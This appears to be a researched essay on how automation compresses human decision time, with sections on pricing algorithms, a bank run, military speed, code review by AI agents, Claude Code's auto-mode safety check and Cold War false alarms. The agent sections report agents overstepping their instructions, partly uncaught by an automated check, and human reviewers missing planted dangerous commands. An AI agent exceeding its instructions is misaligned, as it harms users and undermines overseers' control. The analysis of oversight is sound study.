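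*Time Pressure*, compiled from the same government data by the independent website Singulariki, ranks 894 occupations by how often workers must meet strict deadlines. Judges score 4.73 out of 5, while crossing guards and road flaggers score 2.21, among the lowest. Yet a crossing guard may have only a second or two to stop a child from stepping in front of a car. Counting the decisions made in high-scoring jobs would therefore include many that leave time for review and omit some urgent ones made in low-scoring jobs.

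European data have the same limitation. Eurofound, an EU agency, based its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* on 36,644 interviews in 35 countries. Its *Trends in job quality* reports that transport has the highest share of workers who face tight deadlines and work at high speed most of the time. In industry, the speed of machines and automatic systems is the main influence on the pace of work. A lorry driver may have a tight delivery deadline and two seconds to brake, but only the braking is latency-bound.

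### What AI agents do without people

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more direct view of decisions by AI agents. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Claude, Anthropic's model, then classified each call.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, seemed to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all the calls were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

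The 73% includes actions where a person was involved more loosely than by approving them. When Anthropic checked the results, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none and rarely missed real involvement, so 73% is probably too high. But Anthropic can't see everything its customers do afterwards, and some of them may review an agent's work before using it.

The remaining 27% of calls did not necessarily happen too fast for human review. A company may let an agent act alone because the action is trivial, because reviewers are expensive or because the agent has worked well so far. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The more experienced users had probably come to trust the agent more, since there is no obvious reason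 their deadlines would be shorter.

People also appeared to be less involved in complex work, with some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. This problem comes from limited reviewer capacity and would exist even if no task were urgent.

The 0.8% also doesn't measure the share of decisions that are consequential. An email to a customer may be harmless even if it can't be recalled, and an agent that shuts down a hospital's records system for an hour can do serious damage even if someone later restores it. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests.

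The sample gives more weight to tasks with many steps. An agent that edits 200 files one at a time makes at least 200 tool calls, while an agent that approves a large loan might make only one. The data also come from a single AI company and end in early 2026, so they may not describe the agents that businesses use now.

The study shows that most of the actions these agents took were low-risk and reversible, so it is unlikely that many were both consequential and too urgent for human review. To measure that share, Anthropic would also need to estimate how long each action could have waited and how much harm an error would have done.

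## How one party's automation shortens everyone's time to decide

Two petrol stations face each other across a road in a small town. Each owner changes her price twice a day and needs half an hour to look at the sign opposite, check her costs and choose a new price. If the changes come at random times, there is a 4% chance that the other station changes its price while an owner is deciding. Then one station buys software that changes its price 22 times a day. For the other owner, the chance rises to 37%, and with four such rivals it would be 84%. Her decisions are more often out of date when they take effect, even though she takes no longer to make them.

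This is tempo contagion on a small scale. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to spread through most areas of life. It has five steps:

1. One party automates a decision, so its moves come sooner or more often.
2. What others know about that party goes out of date sooner.
3. Their decision windows shrink, because an answer to an old move is worth less.
4. Those whose review no longer fits the window automate too, put up with the loss or withdraw.
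5. If they automate, their faster moves shorten the first party's window as well.

### What contagion needs

One party's automation shortens its rivals' time to decide only if its moves change what their best decision is. One insurer's ruling on a burst pipe has no bearing on another insurer's claims, so automating the first company's rulings leaves the second with as much time as before. Rivals must also be able to see the move. A company that plans its products twice as fast puts no pressure on anyone until a product appears. Finally, a late response must be worth less than a prompt one. If a rival bank opens a branch that will stand for 30 years, the response can wait for the next board meeting.

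Even where all three conditions hold, faster decisions may spread between firms without getting faster indefinitely. Suppose two firms each take ten days over a decision, and one halves its time for reasons of its own. Each then responds to any cut in the other's time with a cut k times as large, measured in logarithms. If k is below 1, the first firm's total cut is 1/(1 − k²) times its original cut, and the second firm's total is k/(1 − k²) times that original cut. The firms settle at about 4.0 and 6.3 days if k is 0.5, and at about 6 and 9 hours if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the cuts continue until they reach a physical or legal limit.

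Nobody seems to have measured k in any industry. The available studies show whether fast and slow rivals can coexist, and what happens to prices when they do.

### Online shops that kept a weekly schedule

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the prices of allergy drugs at five large US online retailers every hour for about 18 months. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest made extra price changes for the same product over the next two or three days.

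A person could easily have reviewed one price in that time. But large online shops sell several thousand products, and reviewing 5,000 prices at three minutes each would take 250 hours. The retailers probably used software as much to handle the number of prices as to respond quickly.

The weekly retailers charged 28% and 33% more than the fastest one for identical products. They had not matched its speed by the end of the study, which is evidence that contagion isn't automatic. Brown and MacKay's explanation is that a slow shop gains little by posting a low price, because it knows a fast one will undercut it. So the slow shop charges more, the fast shop charges slightly less than that, and both earn more than they would by competing at equal speed. The table shows an example with two firms, where a price and a profit of 1 are the normal competitive result.

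| Pricing technology | Slower firm's price | Faster firm's price | Slower firm's profit | Faster firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One twice as fast | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| One almost instant | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |
| Both equally fast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both follow a fixed rule, best case | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

In this model, the slow firm earns 8% more after its rival becomes twice as fast, and would lose that gain by catching up. In the last row, the slow firm does have a reason to automate. Each firm's software sets its price at 1 plus a third of the other's price. Each firm knows that if it cuts its price, the other will follow part of the way, so neither has a reason to cut. This is only one of many possible outcomes, and it requires software that commits the firms to a rule, not just software that updates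 prices more often.

The model leaves out a lot, including changes in cost and demand that a fast firm can exploit. The higher prices at slow retailers may also have other causes. Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs were not the main cause, but drugstore customers may be more loyal.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Rivals can see these prices too, which is necessary for one station's automation to shorten the others' time to decide. Pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

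The researchers had no list of stations that had adopted automated pricing, so they looked for stations where at least two of three measures changed abruptly within four weeks: how often the station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival's price change. About 30% of stations fitted this pattern. In Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft, margins in two-station markets rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, when both stations adopted. An earlier working paper by Assad put the rise at 28%, so the evidence that margins rose is stronger than the evidence for how much.

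The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then they were more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, and the more expensive station was less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The software had apparently learned that a cut wins few customers if the other station follows immediately, and these faster responses made the markets less competitive.

Average margins did not change where only one of two stations adopted the software. This average gives no evidence that the slower owner suffered, but it could combine a gain at one station with a loss at the other, and it doesn't measure lost customers. The results also don't show that stations automated because their neighbours had. Adoption depended partly on a brand's head office, which could pay for the software and train staff. Researchers could test whether adoption spread between neighbours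 by checking whether independent stations automated sooner when the branded station across the road did.

The whole market sped up. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices went from one cycle of rising and falling a day to seven or eight by early 2026. Software is only one possible cause, because drivers' apps and the reporting law came first.

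Since 1 April 2026, the German government has allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. The Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), a government answer to questions in parliament, reports that the average fell from 20–22 price changes a day to six or seven. For the owner in the opening example, the chance that a rival changes its price during her half hour would fall from 37% to about 13%. In the first month, under 3% of price changes broke the rule, and well over 90% of those violations came within half an hour of noon.

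Slower pricing did not make petrol cheaper. Jung and colleagues estimate that petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre and found no significant change for diesel. They compared only the weeks just before and after the rule began, during an energy crisis, and the effect faded with time. The government also reports that the gap between pump and wholesale prices soon returned to roughly its late-March level. In September, Germany's upper house began considering whether to abolish the rule, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). The rule still shows that a government can lengthen decision windows across a whole market within weeks, and no owner falls behind by obeying it because rivals must obey it too.

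### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Customers, like competitors, can shorten the time a firm has to decide. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew over $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, and its managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion over ten days before regulators closed it in September 2008, a pace at which $40 billion would have taken more than three weeks to leave.

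Legal Dive quotes an explanation that social media spread the alarm instantly and technology let customers withdraw at once. All three conditions for contagion held: each withdrawal made the remaining deposits less safe, other customers soon heard about it, and those who waited risked being too late. More than 90% of the deposits were above the limit for government insurance, and many customers were start-ups that shared the same investors. Those facts probably mattered as much as the banking apps. Large lenders had already withdrawn their money electronically from another US bank, Continental Illinois, in 1984.

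The time regulators had to close the bank had shrunk to about a day. They regained some time because the main payment systems for large transfers did not run at the weekend. By Sunday evening, officials had decided to guarantee all the bank's deposits.

An earlier decision would have saved more than a faster one on the Thursday. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, and the Federal Reserve admits that its supervisors did not appreciate how serious the bank's weaknesses were. They had years to review those weaknesses without time pressure. Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, later called for more "speed, force, and agility", which seems right if it means acting sooner on problems that develop slowly.

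### The "flash war" argument

Armed forces might speed one another up in the same way, though this claim rests on argument rather than measurement. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash of 2010. In his scenario, one side's automated forces mistake a manoeuvre for an attack during a crisis and fire. The other side's forces fire back, and the fighting escalates before either government understands what is happening. Scharre points out that a stock exchange can halt trading to stop a crash, but no equivalent authority can halt a war.

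In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examines the effects of speed before any fighting starts. A government that fears a quick defeat by faster weapons has a reason to give its own weapons more autonomy, or to strike first. Horowitz draws on deterrence theory and military history, and stresses the uncertainty about how such weapons will perform.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay doubt that AI will produce rapid robotic wars. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that better machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable, and they expect AI-enabled conflict to involve a lot of uncertainty and organisational friction. Their argument fits planning a campaign better than a fight between two warships, where machines already do much of the work.

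Unlike a petrol station owner, who can read her rival's price, a general usually can't tell how much the enemy has automated. An army may therefore give up human review out of fear, to match a speed its opponent does not have. Inspections or shared rules could reduce that fear, though software is much harder to inspect than missiles. The argument that one side's automation shortens the other's time to decide is strongest where automated forces operate close together, and weakest for the decision to go to war.

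### Is business speeding up in general?

For ordinary business decisions, the closest evidence on whether one firm's speed spreads to its rivals comes from "Red Queen" studies, named after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. *The Red Queen Effect* (Derfus et al., 2008) studied several thousand competitive moves, such as price cuts and product launches, in 11 industries. Firms that made more moves performed better, but their rivals then made more and faster moves, which took back part of the gain.

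That evidence supports the first and last steps of contagion, since one firm's activity seems to prompt other firms to respond faster. It doesn't show that anyone had too little time to think. A firm may respond sooner because it began preparing earlier, and rising demand could make every firm in an industry more active at once.

If such loops ran freely, the whole economy should have become faster over the decades. Researchers disagree about whether it did. *Same As It Ever Was* (McNamara, Vaaler and Devers, 2003) looked for growing "hypercompetition", in which no firm keeps an advantage for long, and found that US managers in the late 1990s faced markets no more dynamic than their predecessors had. *Schumpeter's Ghost* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2005) found that periods of unusually good performance had become shorter, and not only in high-technology industries.

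The two studies define an advantage differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Wiggins and Ruefli asked how long firms stayed in the top group of performers, and a firm can drop out of that group even if its market is no more turbulent than before. Both studies use data that end in the 1990s, so they can't show what AI is doing now.

Even if Wiggins and Ruefli are right, the effect on human review is small, because a one-week review uses up very little of a lead that lasts for years.

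### What holds the pace down

Some laws limit the pressure to decide faster. Companies planning a large US merger must normally wait 30 days after notifying the government before completing the deal, however quickly their software values the target. Every bidder can use those 30 days for further checks without falling behind. Frequent batch auctions would give share traders a similar but much shorter pause.

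Physical production is harder to rush. A factory takes about three months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. When a chipmaker responds to a rival's new design, an extra day of review adds about 1% to that wait.

How fast a company must decide also depends on how often its customers reconsider their choices. A hospital that renews its software contract every three years will not switch because a supplier releases an update on Wednesday instead of Friday. AI agents may lead customers to reconsider more often. If people let agents compare insurance offers every night instead of once a year, an insurer that reviews its prices once a month could lose customers between reviews.

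An industry may also remove a delay because it finds the delay expensive. Until 2017, buyers and sellers of US shares had three business days after a trade to exchange the money and the shares. Regulators cut this to two days that year and to one in May 2024. Faster settlement reduces the risk that one side fails before it pays, but it also leaves staff less time to find and correct a mistaken trade. The rule changes shortened that time for the whole market, whether or not any firm's rivals had automated.

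### Which slow fields are exposed

The table applies the three conditions to decisions that people now take over days or months. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Decision | Do rivals' moves change it? | Can others see them in time? | Does a late answer lose value? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set retail prices | Yes | Yes | Usually a little | High |
| Make a loan or insurance offer | Yes | Partly, through customers | Yes, while the customer is choosing | High |
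| Offer someone a job | Yes | Partly, through the candidate | Yes | Moderate |
| Bid for a company | Yes | Often | Yes, until a deal is signed | Moderate |
| File a patent application | Yes | Not for about 18 months | Yes | Moderate |
| Examine a patent application | Hardly | Not relevant | Gradually | Low |
| Settle an insurance claim | No | Not relevant | Mainly for the claimant | Low |
| Approve a drug | Hardly | Yes | For patients, whatever rivals do | Low |
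| Sentence an offender | No | Not relevant | Hardly | Very low |

When one party automates, the pressure to decide faster falls mostly on decisions about what to offer someone who can choose between several parties. There is much less pressure on decisions about whether to keep a promise already made or how to apply a law, because no rival could take the case. Many of the decisions that most seriously affect individuals are of this second kind.

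In patenting, automation can hurry applicants without hurrying the examiner. The first inventor to file usually gets the patent, so a company that uses AI to draft applications in a day puts pressure on rivals who take a month. They can't see its application until the patent office publishes it, normally after 18 months, but they know that somebody may file first. The examiner isn't competing to file, so can still spend nineteen hours reviewing an application.

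The examiner gets more work. Automation on one side of a slow process often adds cases without moving any deadline. Suppose a regulator has 60 days to read public comments on a proposed rule, and ten staff who can each read for six hours on 42 working days. With 2,000 comments, they have about 76 minutes for each. If campaigners use AI to send 20,000, they have less than eight minutes. To the staff, this will feel like the petrol station owner's loss of time, but the regulator can fix it by hiring more readers or grouping similar comments.

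## Software development, where review has become the bottleneck

At software companies that use AI agents, the agents write code faster than the staff can check it, much the same problem that a regulator has with 20,000 comments to read. But software rarely has a hard deadline, and most new features would be worth nearly as much a day later, so the field is a good test of whether pressure for speed affects work that can wait. It also has unusually good records, because programmers' tools log the time of every change, comment and approval.

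Most teams change their software through pull requests, which work like this:

1. A developer or an AI agent writes a change and proposes adding it to the shared code.
2. Automated tests run on the change.
3. A colleague reads it and may comment or ask for corrections.
4. Someone approves the change and merges it into the shared code.
5. If it causes trouble later, a developer can revert it, which means undoing it.

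In code review, a colleague reads finished code. A coding agent may also stop much earlier to ask its user for permission to run a command or delete a file. If the user wrongly approves the action, it can do damage before there is any finished code to review. A team can drop either check and keep the other.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by the company's 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so most other companies would probably gain less.

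The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

By these figures, the number of changes that a person reviewed rose about 2.4-fold, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra work by approving about twice as many changes without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a good change needs no comment. But reviewers also had more to read in each change, as the median had grown from 35 lines to 61.

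AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also waited about 15% longer for that first review. The 20% includes waiting as well as deliberation, because a change can wait again after its first review while the reviewer is busy with others. AI-written changes drew 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, so extra corrections don't seem to explain the delay. The AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

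At the worst point in 2025, one change in ten took more than about 66 hours from start to finish. That figure then fell, but in 2026 one in ten changes that received a written human comment still took more than about 73 hours, up from 63 before the surge. The company sped up by sending fewer changes through careful human review, not by doing that review faster.

### Whether the code got worse

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been doing more work overall rather than repairing AI's mistakes.

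Reverts are a crude measure, though. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, and their share of all changes fell only because other changes increased faster. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. Code that works but is hard to maintain may cause no reverts for years. Reading colleagues' code also teaches developers how it works, and a company would need separate comprehension audits to find out whether they still understand it.

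In terms of the break-even rule, the changes that lost human review may have been those where it prevented few errors. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta built to pick out such changes. The number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, and changes made by people had about twice as many lines. The share reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

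The system first applies fixed rules, which exclude, for example, code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause trouble, and an AI reviewer reads the code. By default, only the safest 5% of changes by human authors can qualify, but the limit is 50% for some automated sources with good records. Any change that fails a check goes to a person. The system has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000.

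Changes reviewed by Meta's AI reviewer were reverted at a third of the rate for other changes and caused serious incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The system had picked safe changes to begin with, so these figures don't show that the AI reviewer is better than a person. Adams and colleagues say that the risk model can, for example, flag a tenth of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, whoever reviewed them. Meta's experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That is more informative, although they were judging their own company's system after the fact.

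Median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by over 330%, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close. Either way, the comparison is again between easy changes and harder ones.

### Open-source projects added human review

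In open-source projects, anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which to accept. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 such projects merged more than half of the changes written by AI agents without human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for changes written by people. Maintainers apparently trusted the agents at first, then began to treat their work like anyone else's.

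Agarwal and colleagues warn that results like these can reverse depending on how researchers count. For 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Such counting choices may explain part of the contrast with the company that doubled its output.

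There may also be a real difference between open-source projects and companies. Volunteers who run an open-source project usually have no output target and can leave a change waiting indefinitely. If AI's speed were enough to push people out of review, it should have done so there too. The evidence better fits the idea that companies drop review when managers demand more output than reviewers can handle.

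An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the work left for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. Those with the AI reviewer then reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Human-written changes that the AI had reviewed were merged slightly faster, but those from automated accounts took longer.

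Quick feedback seems to have attracted more submissions. People sent many more in the first month, then fewer than in the comparison group, while automated accounts kept sending more. Most of these accounts ran simple rule-based programs, so the study provides little evidence about how maintainers handle work by AI agents. It does show that a tool meant to relieve reviewers can add to their queue.

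### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file change unless a rule already allowed it. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and small-team subscribers. In this mode, an AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the area where the agent should be working. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

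Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that people had stopped reading approval requests. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if 97% were harmless. The comparison with plans doesn't settle the matter either, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different feature. But the 39% does suggest that people still use their judgement when deciding what to build.

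Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, secretly replacing one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that had no real effect if approved. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught just six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped only from 89% to 89.6%.

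The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose customer database was at risk would probably check commands more carefully. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that doesn't stop to ask for approval can do more paid work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. It also says switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

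Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on the reviewer's skill. As a rough calculation, suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause $5,000 of harm, so the average command carries 50 cents of risk. Reading a request for ten seconds costs about 17 cents at $60 an hour. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands prevents about 7 cents of harm per request, so the reading isn't worth her time even if the delay costs nothing. If she caught 90%, she would prevent 45 cents of harm and the reading would be worthwhile. But if an automated check had already removed 89% of the risk, she could prevent at most 5.5 cents of harm, which is less than the reading costs.

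The delay can also be large, because the agent stops until its user answers. Suppose a two-hour task involves 60 requests. A user who watches the screen and answers each in ten seconds adds ten minutes. If she does other work and answers each after three minutes, she adds three hours. Most of that is time before she notices the requests, which the company can avoid only by paying somebody to watch the screen.

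Many users were already avoiding the wait for approval. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written rules to let some commands through, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. Very few actions in its earlier sample of tool calls had seemed irreversible, so skipping most requests was probably harmless. But a user who approves everything by habit will also approve the rare dangerous action.

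Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but it describes no comparison that would show auto mode caused the increase. The people who use agents most have the strongest reason to switch it on, and they may have been more productive anyway. At the company that doubled its output, early adopters of AI tools were already producing far more than their colleagues before adopting the tools.

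### Delay, capacity, wages or mistakes

The evidence that companies had too few reviewers is strongest for finished code. The chief technology officer's target counted merged changes per engineer, so a change that waited a day counted as much as one merged at once. A target like that pushes a company to complete more reviews but hardly pushes it to make each one faster. More reviewers would have helped here, although they would not help in a trading race.

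The company could probably have afforded human review of every change. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing all 44 of a developer's monthly changes takes about 15 hours, or 9% of a 160-hour month. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $890, close to the $856 a month per developer the company was already spending on Claude Code in April 2026. Longer changes would need more time, and good reviewers may earn more than $60 an hour, but whether to review everything would still have been a spending decision.

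None of these studies measured whether companies cut review to save on wages. Wages matter mainly because companies would have to pay them to end the shortage. A manager who sees no rise in reverts has little reason to spend that money, even if reverts are a poor measure of what review prevents.

Delay certainly occurred, but the studies contain no data on lost customers or on rivals that released a feature first. Fear of competitors may have prompted the order to double output, but He and colleagues studied only what happened after the order. Delay probably matters more when users approve single actions, because an agent often can't take its next step until the user has approved the previous one.

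Poor human performance is the best-supported reason for automating the approval of single actions, although the main evidence is one experiment by the seller. It is a much weaker reason to stop reviewing finished code. The testers in that experiment saw a long series of mostly harmless commands, while a colleague reading a pull request sees a complete piece of work and has time to ask what it is for.

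The results show that companies can remove human review from work that has no hard deadline, but not that slow deliberation forced them to. Establishing tempo contagion would require evidence that one company's faster releases left its rivals with less time to review their own, and none of these studies looked for that.

### Faster AI research at Anthropic

Delay may do more harm at companies that build AI models, where one experiment often depends on the result of the last. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

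The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have bought more computing power to test the extra ideas. He uses a model in which

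research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

If labour and computing both double, progress doubles too, but doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast.

When research moves twice as fast, a three-day review that researchers have to wait for holds up as much progress as a six-day review did before. If the faster pace also produces twice as many results to check, the same reviewers have half as long for each. More reviewers could handle the extra results.

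Human review doesn't seem to be slowing Anthropic's research much at present, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Reviewers may be keeping up, working while the research continues, or examining only a small part of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

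*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September, in the middle of METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. This fits the argument that a company can't easily slow down alone, although a few weeks is too short to judge whether Anthropic would have done so.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents' actions and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. The figures would be more informative about human review if they also covered how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the outcome.

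## Human deliberation as a check on false alarms

A ballistic missile launch cannot be reversed, unlike most software changes that a reviewer should have stopped. Several times during the Cold War, US and Soviet warning systems falsely reported attacks, and the officers on duty had only minutes to discover the error. These are among the best-documented cases in which a short delay may have prevented a disaster. In most cases, the officers used the time mainly to check a second source of evidence.

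### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a warning system detects every attack but also raises one false alarm a year, and the yearly chance of a real attack is one in 10,000. Over 10,000 years it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and one real one, so a given alarm is about 0.01% likely to be real.

Now add a second, independent check that confirms every real attack and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. About 100 of the 10,000 false alarms pass it, so an alarm that passes is about 1% likely to be real. More generally, if a is the chance of an attack in some period, r the number of false alarms expected in that period, and n the number of checks that each wrongly confirm a share f of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real is

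a / (a + r × fⁿ).

The same alarm is much more believable in a crisis. The second row of the table shows a two-week crisis with an assumed 1% chance of attack and false alarms as frequent as before.

| | No second check | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| Two-week crisis | 21% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The benefit of multiple checks depends on the checks being independent. If two screens show data from the same faulty computer, the second adds nothing. Each check also takes time, and a commander who has to decide before one finishes can rely only on the earlier checks.

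Real warning systems produce many more than one doubtful signal a year. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences officers held to assess readings at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, there were 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the next stage, which brings in senior officers, and none reached the last, which brings in the president. Assuming a one in 10,000 annual chance of attack, each of the roughly 98 possible threats a year had about a one in a million chance of being real.

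### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles because a simulated attack had got into the live system. The simulation was software for testing NORAD's computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual explanation, that a training tape was to blame, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

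One older US radar system gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the coast. A memo by Harold Brown, the defence secretary, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), describes how officers used those minutes during the 1979 false alarm. Satellites and radars also sent data directly to other command centres, where officers noticed within 60 seconds that these sensors were working normally and showed no missiles. They formally judged the alarm false in under six minutes, according to Brown, or eight, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

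The second sensor prevented a worse error here, helped by a procedure that made people compare it with the display. The same was true in the early hours of 3 June 1980. A screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon afterwards 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that SAC told its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines in less than two minutes. When SAC phoned NORAD, NORAD's screens showed no missiles, and neither did the direct feeds from the sensors. Different command centres were also receiving reports of different attacks, and one display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

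Officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong, but they did not end the conference until 32 minutes after the first false display. A 46-cent chip had failed and was putting 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros. The fault recurred on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. SAC then changed its rule to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting the bombers.

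*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a 4 a.m. call about a radar that had reported, with high confidence, a missile about to land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The rules technically required the duty officer to bring in more senior people, but he held back because a second radar had not confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom noted that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but only with data too uncertain to support a confident decision.

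The missiles detected in March 1980 were real, but they were part of a Soviet exercise. One missile's possible paths included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew where the missiles would come down.

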